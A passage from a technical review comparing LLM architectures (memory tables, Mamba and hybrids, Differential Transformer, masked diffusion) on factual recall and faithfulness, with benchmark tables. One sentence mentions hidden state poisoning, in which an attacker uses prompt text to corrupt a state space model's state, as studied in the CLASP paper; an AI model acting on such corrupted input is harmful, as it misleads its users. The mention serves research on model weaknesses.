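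DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026), and the model's technical report lists Engram among the extensions to its architecture (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch rows from ordinary computer memory before the network needs them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed generation by less than 3%.

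The release of DeepSeek V4.1 does not show whether Engram makes a large model more accurate. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, a Chinese news article, reports that the model has 552 billion parameters and outperforms DeepSeek's V4 Pro except in knowledge. The model also has new attention layers and new training data, so comparing it with older models cannot isolate Engram's effect.

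### Memory blocks for each topic

Unlike the designs so far, which choose memory rows at every token, the model in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) chooses them only once, based on the question's topic. The Apple researchers wanted a small model that could run on a phone and fetch specialised knowledge from slower storage.

The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by similarity, then split each cluster into 16 more, continuing until they had four levels. Clusters at most levels have their own block of parameters, which act as extra neurons in the feed-forward layers. For each question, the software finds the closest cluster at each level and adds those clusters' blocks to the model. A block about chemical elements changes only when the model trains on similar documents, so text about other subjects can't overwrite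 it.

To check whether the topic matters, Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block of the same size and used it for every question. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks, which include TriviaQA and Natural Questions but also common-sense tests.

| Base model | Base alone | With generic block | With fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410M | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
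| 1.4B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The smallest model, with 18 million fetched parameters, nearly matched the 410-million-parameter model that had no memory. Fetching by topic added 4.6 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

Memory improved accuracy most on rare facts. For the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83%. The researchers also added memory to existing models. Llama 3.2 1B, which already gave 96.6% of all atomic numbers correctly, did not improve with memory. A larger or better-trained transformer can evidently learn these facts without a memory bank.

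On the same kind of average, retrieved Wikipedia passages raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.9 to 49.2, while memory blocks raised it to 52.4 with less computation. The comparison is biased towards the blocks, because the models with memory had trained on twice as many tokens and the retrieval system was basic. The 410-million-parameter model scored 41.6 with passages, 44.5 with blocks and 45.7 with both, so the two methods also work together.

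### Networks that imitate a retriever

The nearest-neighbour language model kNN-LM looks up similar contexts in a datastore and mixes the words that followed them into its prediction. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) train a separate network to predict what that lookup would return, then discard the datastore. For 5 billion tokens of text, a 4-gigabyte network replaces about 40 terabytes of stored vectors.

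The network reads the main model's vector for the current token, taken from about 70% of the way up the stack. Its training loss combines two goals:

loss = 0.4 × (difference from the kNN prediction) + 0.6 × (−log p(actual next token))

The first term matters because nearest neighbours show several plausible next words, while the training text shows only one. When the model answers, the software mixes the two predictions as kNN-LM does. Unlike a memory table, this network uses all of its billion parameters at every token. It is still faster than retrieval because the model has no passages to read.

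*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by combining an unchanged language model with two trained memories, one that reads the model's internal vectors, as in MLP Memory, and one that reads the text itself. At every token, a small router sets the weight of each based on how uncertain the main model's prediction is and how much the memories' predictions differ from it. A separate store holds questions and answers as readable entries. If a gate classifies a stored entry as fitting the question, the system copies its answer word for word.

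Both teams tested Mistral 7B. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, is the baseline that adds about as many parameters as MLP Memory. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the score here reflects whether the model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. The average also includes WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions.

| Added to Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | Average of five |
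|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 57.7 | 21.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| LoRA on Wikipedia | 18.2 | 61.6 | 16.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 |
| Retrieved passages | 22.6 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 33.4 |
| MLP Memory | 25.2 | 61.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 26.2 | 63.5 | 23.0 | 35.1 | 37.1 |

Both designs score higher on average than retrieval, but the retrieval baseline looks weak. Wei and colleagues found that retrieved Wikipedia passages lowered Llama 2 7B's Natural Questions score from 23.2 to 14.6. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Wikipedia passages raised the same model's score by 8 points, so a well-built retrieval system would probably have beaten MLP Memory on this test.

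Mixture-of-Memories had a further advantage over the other systems in these tests because Lu and colleagues filled its readable store with questions and answers from the benchmarks' own training sets, which can closely resemble the test questions. In a separate experiment, the store alone added 7.9 to 8.9 points on three benchmarks. The second trained memory, attached to Llama 3.1 8B by itself, added only 1 to 2 points on Natural Questions and almost nothing on TriviaQA. Much of the system's gain may therefore come from the readable store, which works like a database.

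On TruthfulQA, MLP Memory gained 0.5 points with Mistral and 0.9 with Llama 2, but retrieval gained more with both models. Mixture-of-Memories gained 3.0 points with Mistral and 2.4 with Llama 3.1 8B. TruthfulQA measures resistance to misconceptions more than knowledge of obscure names and dates, and a model can do well on it by ranking the listed answers correctly even if it would write a false answer on its own.

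The abstract of *MLP Memory* also reports up to 10 points fewer hallucinations on HaluEval. In that test, a model reads a piece of text and judges whether it contains a false or unsupported statement. MLP Memory raised Mistral's accuracy from 54.0% to 64.1% on question-answering examples, slightly less than retrieval did (65.1%). Mistral therefore got better at spotting other models' errors, but Wei and colleagues did not measure whether it made fewer errors in its own writing.

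### Can anyone read, source or correct what a table holds?

A row in a memory table is a list of numbers that nobody can read or correct directly, unlike an entry in a knowledge base. Each answer also mixes many rows, so there is no single source to cite. These limits are the main objection to storing facts this way, because a user cannot tell a recalled fact from an invented one by looking at the rows.

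Engram is slightly easier to inspect, because anyone can calculate which rows the words "Mary Shelley" select. But other phrases share those rows, and the numbers in them still have no readable meaning.

One approach is to store each topic or document in a known part of the network. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the one-sixteenth of their memory bank that best matched questions about atomic numbers, accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. Blocking memory this way removes a whole topic, so it is too coarse for correcting a single fact.

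*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) isolates individual documents by giving each one its own combination of neurons. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". For each Wikipedia article, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks to activate. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, so the model can keep about 6 million articles apart without a separate module for each.

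Facts end up in the sinks without anyone choosing which ones go there. Every article changes the shared neurons, so later articles tend to overwrite a fact that appears only once. The fact survives in its own article's sinks because few other articles activate them. Once the sinks predict the fact, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to store it.

An engineer deletes an article by switching off its sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, this removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts also found in others, much as retraining the model without the article would have. Methods that adjust the weights of a finished model damaged related facts as fast as the targeted ones. The deletion was also hard to undo. After the researchers removed the Harry Potter books, further training on extracts restored the knowledge no faster than a model that had never seen the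 books learned it, whereas ten training steps reversed one of the older methods.

This answers part of the objection, because the engineer knows which document a set of sinks belongs to and can estimate that document's influence by comparing answers with its sinks on and off. But the engineer still can't read the facts inside the sinks or replace a wrong date with the right one. If several articles repeat an error, it ends up in the shared neurons, so switching off one article's sinks doesn't remove it. Ghosal and colleagues also had to define the documents before training.

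The isolation can also fail. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an earlier design by the same three researchers, it failed when too large a share of the sinks was active for each text, and weakened when half the copies of a repeated text had inconsistent labels.

The design also doesn't make a model more accurate. A model built this way recalled article-specific facts about as well as an ordinary transformer of equal size, in tests where the researchers switched on the sinks for the correct article. A chatbot would have to identify that article from the user's question, which is the same search problem that retrieval systems have.

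Mixture-of-Memories instead adds new facts to its readable store and leaves its trained memories unchanged. Lu and colleagues took 200 questions that each model got wrong, wrote the answers into an empty store and asked again. Accuracy rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral. Of 400 previously correct answers, one changed, with the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* going from 2017 to a date in 2018. The questions were worded exactly like the stored ones, so the test shows that the system can read back an entry but doesn't show whether it would recognise a rephrased question. It also shows that correcting facts in a model with a learned memory still takes an external store, like the one from which Feldman and colleagues deleted entries.

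### Wrong answers and abstention

None of the results from these memory designs separate wrong answers from declined ones. Berges, Cheng, Pouransari and their colleagues report accuracy and how well the models predict text. The studies of MLP Memory and Mixture-of-Memories also report TruthfulQA scores, which give no credit for declining.

If a model answers every question, higher accuracy means fewer false statements. A rise from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA would cut wrong answers from 51.2 to 49.3 per 100 questions. If a model is trained to decline when unsure, the table might help by turning some declined questions into right answers, or hurt by making the model more confident about facts it has only partly learned.

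One reason for concern is that a product-key lookup always returns its k best rows, and the softmax makes their weights add up to one even if every match is poor. A question about an invented novel therefore gets a result with the same total weight as a question about *Frankenstein*. Co-LMLM, by contrast, inserts nothing when the similarity falls below a threshold. Engram's gate can suppress rows that don't fit, but the network still predicts a next token. The gate in Mixture-of-Memories likewise returns a rejected question to the trained memories and the main model, which then answer it.

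Deleting knowledge leads to the same behaviour. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off the Harry Potter sinks and gave the model the first words of the series, about Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive, it continued with a fluent report on a city council meeting. With the facts removed, the model had no way to indicate that they were missing.

A low match score or a nearly closed gate could in principle signal that the table holds nothing relevant. Testing this would require training a table model and a matched mixture of experts to decline questions in the same way, then comparing how many wrong answers each gives when both attempt the same share of questions.

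## Do recurrent models or altered attention make fewer errors?

Recurrent models and altered attention change how information moves between tokens, so they should affect faithfulness to a supplied text more than recall of facts. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. State space models recall facts at least as well as transformers trained on the same data, but they respond differently to text in the prompt, and researchers disagree about whether they follow it more or less closely. In a small test, the Differential Transformer, which alters attention, wrote more faithful summaries than a matched baseline.

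### A memory of fixed size

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the state. When token t arrives with vector x, each layer updates its state h and computes an output y:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

A controls how much of the old state is kept, B controls how the new token is added to it, and C controls what the layer reads out. Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.9, and B and C are 1. A token that adds 10 to the state still contributes 9 one token later, 3.5 after 10 tokens and 0.05 after 50. A real state has many numbers that fade at different rates, so some of them can hold information for much longer.

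In early state space models, A, B and C were the same for every token. Mamba, the best-known recent design, is selective, meaning it computes B and C from the current token. This lets "Shelley" change the state a lot and "the" hardly at all.

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. After 10,000 tokens, a transformer can still look up the exact tokens of an author's name on the first page. Mamba's state is the same size after 10,000 tokens as after 10, so it has to discard detail. In return, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

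Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer. Examples include Jamba, from the company AI21, and Google's RecurrentGemma.

A recurrent model's state holds information from the prompt, while facts learned in training are stored in the weights, as in a transformer. A question about who wrote *Frankenstein* takes about ten tokens, so the size of the state should hardly affect the answer.

### The claim that state space models hallucinate less

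InfoQ's *The State Space Solution to Hallucinations* attributes the errors of AI search tools to the transformer. It argues that transformers produce likely text instead of true text, while state space models keep key facts in a controlled memory. It predicts that a search tool such as Perplexity would check sources one by one and repeat less misinformation if it were rebuilt on a state space model.

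The first part of this argument also applies to Mamba, which learns to predict the next token too. Nothing in its state update compares one source with another. The article's evidence comes from robotics, tumour scans and general benchmarks. For example, it reports that a hybrid with 7% attention layers beat a transformer with 8 billion parameters by an average of 2.65 points on twelve standard tasks. This is a good result for a more efficient design, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes false statements.

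InfoQ also concedes that transformers are better at copying long passages and retrieving exact details from much earlier in a text. A search tool needs both abilities to report a name or date correctly.

### Twenty tests and no overall winner

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, ranging from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 20 tasks. Some tasks, such as closed-book questions and fact checking, measured factuality, while others, such as summarisation, reading comprehension and following instructions, measured faithfulness.

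Neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more often overall, but they seemed to differ on two tests, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA covers both famous and obscure subjects. In MemoTrap, a model must finish a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. For example, a prompt might require a saying that begins "Better late than" and ends with "early". A model that writes "never" has repeated the memorized proverb instead of following the instruction.

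The table shows four pairs of models of similar size. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

| Model | Type | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Transformer | 17.5 | 22.9 | 58.7 | 38.9 |
| FalconMamba 7B | State space | 0.7 | 26.0 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Transformer | 13.6 | 14.7 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | Hybrid | 7.6 | 13.4 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
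| Mixtral 8x7B | Transformer | 31.9 | 37.4 | 79.2 | 36.1 |
| Jamba | Hybrid | 0.4 | 25.6 | 58.3 | 69.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | 6.0 | 8.0 | 27.4 | 51.0 |
| Mamba 2.8B | State space | 11.9 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 47.3 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that recurrent models and hybrids do worse on rare facts but stay closer to the prompt. The first three pairs fit that description. Pythia and Mamba, which were trained on the same data, show the opposite on both tests. The researchers suggest that 300 billion training tokens were too few for the pattern to appear, since most of the other models were trained on more than a trillion. That may be right, but the general claim then rests on pairs whose models also differ in their training.

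### Why the PopQA gap is hard to believe

FalconMamba answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly but less than 1% of PopQA questions, many of which are about famous subjects. Mamba 2.8B is less than half the size and did far worse on TriviaQA, but it scored 11.9% on PopQA. FalconMamba's low PopQA score is therefore unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

FalconMamba also has a higher average than Falcon on closed-book questions, 39.9 against 33.0. The average is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because three of its eight scores come from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and those three account for the whole lead. FalconMamba leads by 3 points on Natural Questions and 5 on TriviaQA, which are better measures of recall.

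The likeliest explanation is that some models gave correct answers in a form that the scoring rejected. This is an inference, not something Huang and colleagues tested, but other scores in their results support it:

- PopQA scores dropped sharply when a model's style of answering changed. Instruction training cut Llama 2 7B's PopQA score from 20.0 to 7.0 but its TriviaQA score only from 64.6 to 57.4.
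- Jamba's TriviaQA score rose from 58.3 to 68.5 when the prompt contained 64 worked examples instead of 8. Mixtral's fell from 79.2 to 77.1, so Jamba apparently had more to gain from seeing the expected format.

RecurrentGemma 2B's score is less extreme, at 7.6 against 13.6 for Gemma 2B. The two models did about equally well on TriviaQA, so RecurrentGemma may have a real weakness on obscure facts. Reading a sample of its answers would show how many were right but badly formatted.

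### What MemoTrap rewards

Pythia 160M, the smallest transformer in the study, had the highest MemoTrap score of any transformer, 72.4, but answered almost no PopQA or TriviaQA questions correctly. Llama 3 70B, one of the best at recalling facts, scored 33.0 on MemoTrap. A high score can reflect a lack of knowledge, because a model that never learned a proverb is not drawn toward its familiar ending.

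FalconMamba answers more trivia questions correctly than Falcon, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its score. Its 20-point lead on MemoTrap may show a real difference in how it follows instructions, but that difference could come from its training data as well as its layers.

MemoTrap also affects the study's finding that recurrent models stop becoming more faithful at a small size. Mamba's average faithfulness score was 34.4 with 130 million parameters and 34.5 with 2.8 billion, but that average includes both a fall on MemoTrap, from 71.6 to 47.3, and a rise in summarising news articles, from 11.9 to 19.4.

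### Replacing the attention layers of one model

To control for training data, Huang and colleagues started from one transformer, Llama 3 8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers on web text. For comparison, they reset the same number of attention layers to random values and retrained them. The last column of the table is calculated from the published changes after instruction training.

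| Version of Llama 3 8B | Factuality | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.1 | 37.6 | 47.7 |
| A quarter of attention layers reset | 43.2 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| A quarter replaced with Mamba | 42.9 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Half of attention layers reset | 39.0 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Half replaced with Mamba | 39.1 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Factuality fell by about 9 points whether half the layers were Mamba layers or retrained attention layers. The loss therefore seems to come from disturbing a trained network, not from the kind of layer. This is the study's best evidence that attention has no special advantage in recalling facts. However, every version took its feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's knowledge, from the original model.

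Before instruction training, the version with half its layers replaced was 4 points more faithful than the version with half its layers reset. Most of that lead came from judging whether other texts contained hallucinations and from following instructions. The lead was only 1 to 2 points on reading comprehension and summarisation.

Instruction training then removed the lead, raising faithfulness by 4.5 points in the reset version and 0.1 in the Mamba version. Huang and colleagues saw a similar contrast among the released models. Llama 3 8B gained 10 points and Mistral 7B nearly 5, while FalconMamba and RecurrentGemma did not improve and Jamba lost 7. They suggest that recurrent layers may follow the context well without this training. Chatbots have nearly always had instruction training, so the lead is of little use to someone choosing one.

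### Does a state space model believe what it reads?

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) examined Pythia and Mamba more closely in *From Architecture to Output*. Both model families were trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, so paired models differ mainly in how they combine information across the text, though their training settings and some other parts of the networks also differ.

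Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B each got 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions right, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182. Scores this low could hide a moderate difference in recall, as Sadi and colleagues acknowledge. Mamba did better on easier questions about capitals, authors and other well-known facts, answering 103 of 111 correctly to Pythia's 95. It also scored higher on TriviaQA in Huang and colleagues' tests. A fixed-size state evidently doesn't stop a model from storing facts in its weights.

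One possible reason is that the two designs learn similar internal concepts. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported that 99.98% of the features they extracted from a small Mamba model aligned with a feature in a small Pythia model. However, they counted an overlap above 0.35 as alignment, a threshold they chose after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. They also gave no figure for how much unrelated features overlap, so the result is weak evidence.

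In their main experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a text whose other lines were true and unrelated. They used two worked examples with invented facts to instruct the model to answer only from the text, then asked it about the planted statement. The table shows the results for texts of 31 lines, with Pythia first in each pair.

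| Sizes (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without the text, of 111 | Repeated the planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 94.6% / 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 97.3% / 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 96.4% / 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 95.5% / 76.3% |

Pythia almost always repeated the falsehood planted in the text. Mamba did so less often and usually gave the true answer from memory instead. The gap remained among facts that both models in a pair knew, so Mamba's greater knowledge doesn't explain it. An inability to read the planted line doesn't explain it either, because when the text gave a true fact that Mamba 2.8B did not know, the model repeated that fact in 7 of 8 cases.

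Whether Mamba's behaviour is better depends on the measure. The true answer, "Canberra", disobeys the instruction to answer only from the text, which gives the false answer "Sydney". Mamba was therefore more factual in this experiment but less faithful to the text. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion from MemoTrap that recurrent models rely more on the prompt.

Another of Huang and colleagues' tests, NQ-Swap, is closer to the planted-fact experiment. It replaces the right answer in a passage with a different name and scores a model on how often it follows the altered passage. Falcon scored about 24 and FalconMamba 4, while Mixtral scored 46 and Jamba 30, as calculated from the published averages. The Gemma and RecurrentGemma models scored about the same. These results don't support the idea that recurrent models follow the prompt more closely, though answer format may have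 lowered FalconMamba's score here too.

The distance between the instruction and the answer may explain part of the conflict. A MemoTrap instruction is a single sentence just before the answer, so the state should still retain it, whereas a planted line can be 30 lines back. In Mamba 2.8B, the share of falsehoods repeated fell from 93.7% in 9-line texts to 76.3% in 31-line texts, and in the longer texts it was lowest when the planted line was in the middle. Pythia's share fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Sadi and colleagues cannot rule out that Mamba's state held the planted line too weakly to override a memorised fact.

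Mamba may resist falsehoods because it retains the prompt poorly, not because it detects that they are false. The strength of the memorised fact also mattered. Across the four pairs, Mamba accepted a false author for a well-known book 35% of the time, compared with 83% for Pythia. Mamba accepted a false capital 67% of the time.

This would have both a benefit and a drawback in a system with retrieval. A model that relies on its memory is less likely to be misled by a bad passage, but it is also harder to update with new information. Izacard and colleagues could update Atlas by swapping in a newer version of Wikipedia only because the model followed the passages it retrieved.

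### Recalling pairs from the prompt

Summarising a document or answering questions about it often requires remembering which name goes with which fact. Researchers study this ability with associative recall, a task in which a model reads a list of pairs and must then give the partner of one item. For example, after reading "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", a model prompted with "C" should output 3.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models on lists of 32 pairs, using vectors of 16 to 256 entries. With 256 entries, attention gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and it did almost as well at every size from 32 up. At 256 entries, Mamba reached 90% and DeltaNet, another recurrent design, reached 85%. Two older designs, Hyena and H3, reached 30% and 1%. Based, which alternates a simplified form of attention with layers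 that mix neighbouring tokens, reached 98.5%.

To see how each model found the answer, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key, such as "C", and then restored the original activations at one place in the network. If the right answer came back, the network was using information stored there. Attention worked in two steps:

1. At the value "3", an early layer recorded that the token before it was "C".
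2. When "C" appeared again at the end, a later layer looked for the token carrying that record and copied "3".

Mamba usually did both jobs in a single layer, relying on a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. Without that convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. This suggests that the state update alone was not enough to link each key with its value.

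Real sentences rarely put the two items side by side, so the researchers built a second task in which the number of tokens between them varied. It is like reading that John had chicken and Mary had pork, then saying who ate the chicken. Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every width. However, the task used only 20 symbols, and some pairings were more common than others, so a model could partly guess.

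A fixed state can therefore hold dozens of associations, and how well it does so depends heavily on design details. But a contract or medical record may contain hundreds of names and numbers, many more than a list of 32 pairs. Attention keeps all of them available, while a fixed state has to compress them.

### Hybrids released in 2025 and 2026

Adding a few attention layers can give a recurrent model access to exact tokens while preserving most of its efficiency. *CLASP* (2026), a study of attacks on hybrid models, describes Jamba and NVIDIA's Nemotron models as matching or surpassing transformers on standard benchmarks while being considerably more efficient. It says that hybrids used to lag on deep reasoning, but that the recent Nemotron-3 family achieves leading results on difficult multi-step tasks.

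Matching a transformer on standard benchmarks is only indirect evidence about factual errors, because those benchmarks test reasoning and common sense as well as recall. More direct evidence comes from Kinderman and colleagues, who tested the hybrid model Nemotron-3-Nano with and without their retrieval system. Despite its attention layers, the model could answer almost no questions about facts hidden in a very long text. Without a matched transformer tested on the same questions, the result does not show whether the recurrent layers caused the failure.

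A hybrid's lower cost could reduce errors indirectly. If it does as well as a transformer, its developer can spend the savings on a larger network, more training text or more searches. That would be a reason to use hybrids even if recurrent layers have no direct effect on accuracy.

*CLASP* also warns that state space layers have weaknesses that pure transformers don't share. It studies hidden state poisoning, in which an attacker uses text in the prompt to corrupt the model's state.

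### Subtracting one attention map from another

Another way to change how information moves is to keep attention but make it more selective. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a long document full of irrelevant text can draw weight away from the sentence that contains the answer. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Transformer*, call this attention noise. Their design gives each head two sets of queries and keys, computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other:

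DiffAttn(X) = ( softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d) ) V

Here λ is a number that the model learns, with an initial value of 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deepest layers. The idea resembles noise-cancelling headphones, which subtract the sound common to two signals.

Suppose a prompt contains one token that names the author of *Frankenstein* and three irrelevant ones, and λ is 0.6:

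| Token | First map | Second map | First − 0.6 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's name | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Each irrelevant token | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The author's name had 40% of the weight in the first map and has 85% of the weight that remains after the subtraction. With λ at 0.8, each irrelevant token would have a weight of −0.04, so the head would subtract that token's information instead of adding a little of it, which ordinary attention cannot do.

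Each of these heads is twice as large as an ordinary transformer's, so the model has half as many to keep the number of parameters about equal. The tests below compared two models with about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Both received documents containing the correct facts and had to summarise them or answer questions about them. GPT-4o judged whether each output was accurate and free of hallucinations.

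| Test | Task | Transformer | Differential Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summaries | 44% | 53% |
| CNN/DM | Summaries | 32% | 41% |
| MultiNews | Summaries | 42% | 61% |
| Qasper | Questions about one document | 28% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | Questions about several documents | 36% | 46% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions about several documents | 29% | 36% |

Each score covers only 100 examples, so a gap of 7 to 11 points on one test could be chance. But the new design scored higher on all six tests, and its average lead of 11 points over 600 examples is too large to dismiss as chance. On average, more than half of its outputs still failed the check.

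The results of a recall test fit the proposed explanation. The researchers hid six sentences in a text of 4,000 tokens, each giving a number for a city, and asked for two of the numbers. The Differential Transformer found them 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the transformer. When the answer was at the end of the text, its normalised attention score was 0.40 in the Differential Transformer and 0.09 in the transformer.

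These results concern faithfulness, because the facts were in the prompt, and give no reason to expect better recall of facts from the weights. The comparison also lacks a larger transformer. According to *Differential Transformer*, the design needs only about 65% as many parameters as an ordinary transformer to predict text equally well. It would therefore be fairer to compare the 3-billion-parameter model with an ordinary transformer of about 4.5 billion parameters, and the 11-point lead might then shrink.

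### Replications and revisions

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own Differential Transformer because the original weights were not public. It again predicted text better than a standard transformer, but their analysis changed the explanation. The two attention maps agreed more on unimportant tokens than on important ones, as noise cancelling would require. However, subtracting one map from the other usually produced less concentrated weights than ordinary attention, and many irrelevant tokens received negative weights instead of weights near zero.

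They attribute the gains to these negative weights, to less duplication among heads, and to smoother training, which depended on letting the model learn λ. They also found that the design uses considerably more computation and memory than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, which strengthens the case for comparing it with a larger standard transformer.

*NDT* (2026) also questions the noise explanation. It proposes that the maps specialise in different aspects of the text and work better when the model combines them than when it subtracts one. Its experiments cover only sentiment analysis, so they provide little evidence about factual errors.

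Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, which adds a similar subtraction to an already trained model. It leaves the attention maps unchanged and subtracts a learned transformation from the output of selected heads. Training Llama 3.2 3B with DEX on 887 million tokens raised its average score on eleven language tests from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best of the other fine-tuning methods reached 61.9. Two tests accounted for about 90% of the gain, one on working out what a pronoun refers to and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on the other nine rose by about half a point on average, and none of the eleven tests measures how often a model invents facts.

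*Integral Transformer* (2025) reduces attention noise by a different method, and *Differential Mamba* (2025) applies the same subtraction to a state space model.

*Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video model, reports that differential attention became unstable at billions of parameters and that the project returned to ordinary attention. The paper does not investigate the cause. The researchers who introduced differential attention had used it to train language models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the instability may be specific to the video project.

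*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) revises the design to make it simpler, faster and more stable in training. The new version adds parameters for the second set of queries, and the two attention maps it subtracts share keys and values. It generates text as fast as an ordinary transformer, which removes one practical objection to the original.

Ordinary attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested several changes that relax this rule or filter out noise, training each variant three times at four sizes, from 10 million to 350 million parameters, with the same data in the same order. At 124 million parameters, the variants differed in perplexity, but their accuracy varied no more than it did between repeated runs of the same design.

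## Would generating text other than one token at a time help?

Several designs change the order in which a model writes, or train it to predict something other than the next token. Most keep the transformer's layers. Masked diffusion models are the best tested. In published comparisons, they usually recall fewer facts than similar token-by-token models, though differences in training explain part of the gap. Very few studies have tested the other designs on factual questions.

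### How a masked diffusion model writes

LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, is a transformer in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. During training, the software hides a random share t of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts all the hidden ones at once:

loss = −(1/t) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all visible tokens), for every hidden token i

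To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and repeats three steps until none are left:

1. The network predicts a token for every blank, with a probability for each.
2. The software keeps the most probable predictions and turns the rest back into blanks.
3. The network predicts again, now with the kept tokens in view.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and when. The answer has six tokens, and the software keeps two of them per round. The probabilities in this example are invented.

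| Round | Blank 1 | Blank 2 | Blank 3 | Blank 4 | Blank 5 | Blank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Percy, 0.45 | Shelley, 0.90 (kept) | wrote, 0.40 | it, 0.60 | in, 0.85 (kept) | 1820, 0.30 |
| 2 | Mary, 0.80 (kept) | Shelley | published, 0.55 | it, 0.75 (kept) | in | 1818, 0.50 |
| 3 | Mary | Shelley | published, 0.80 (kept) | it | in | 1818, 0.70 (kept) |

"Percy" was wrong, but its probability was low, so the software blanked it out and the next round replaced it. If "Percy" had scored 0.95 in round 1, the software would have kept it. LLaDA never changes a token it has kept, so the later rounds would have had to fit the rest of the sentence around the wrong name, even if "Mary" had become far more probable.

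Filling several blanks at once can also combine parts of two different answers. If a model is evenly split between Mary Shelley and Bram Stoker and draws the first name and surname independently in the same round, half its answers will be "Mary Stoker" or "Bram Shelley". A token-by-token model chooses the surname after the first name, so it can avoid this.

The average loss of LLaDA, a diffusion model, is an upper bound on the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so LLaDA also learns to match the distribution of text. There is therefore no reason, by Kalai and colleagues' argument, to expect diffusion to reduce errors on facts seen only once.

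### The case for diffusion

A diffusion model can use words on both sides of a blank, which might help with the reversal curse, where a model recalls a fact in one direction but not the other. Calderon and colleagues saw this failure even in leading models. Nie and colleagues report that their diffusion model, LLaDA, performs consistently in both directions and beat GPT-4o at recalling the previous line of a poem. This is a fairly narrow test, but it measures a real weakness.

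The other argument is that a model working on the whole answer can fix an early mistake before it causes more. Inception, which sells diffusion models called Mercury, writes in *Introducing Mercury, the first commercial-scale diffusion large language model* that such models "can correct mistakes and hallucinations". If LeCun's compounding-error argument is right, the benefit should be largest in long answers.

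### Do diffusion models make fewer factual errors?

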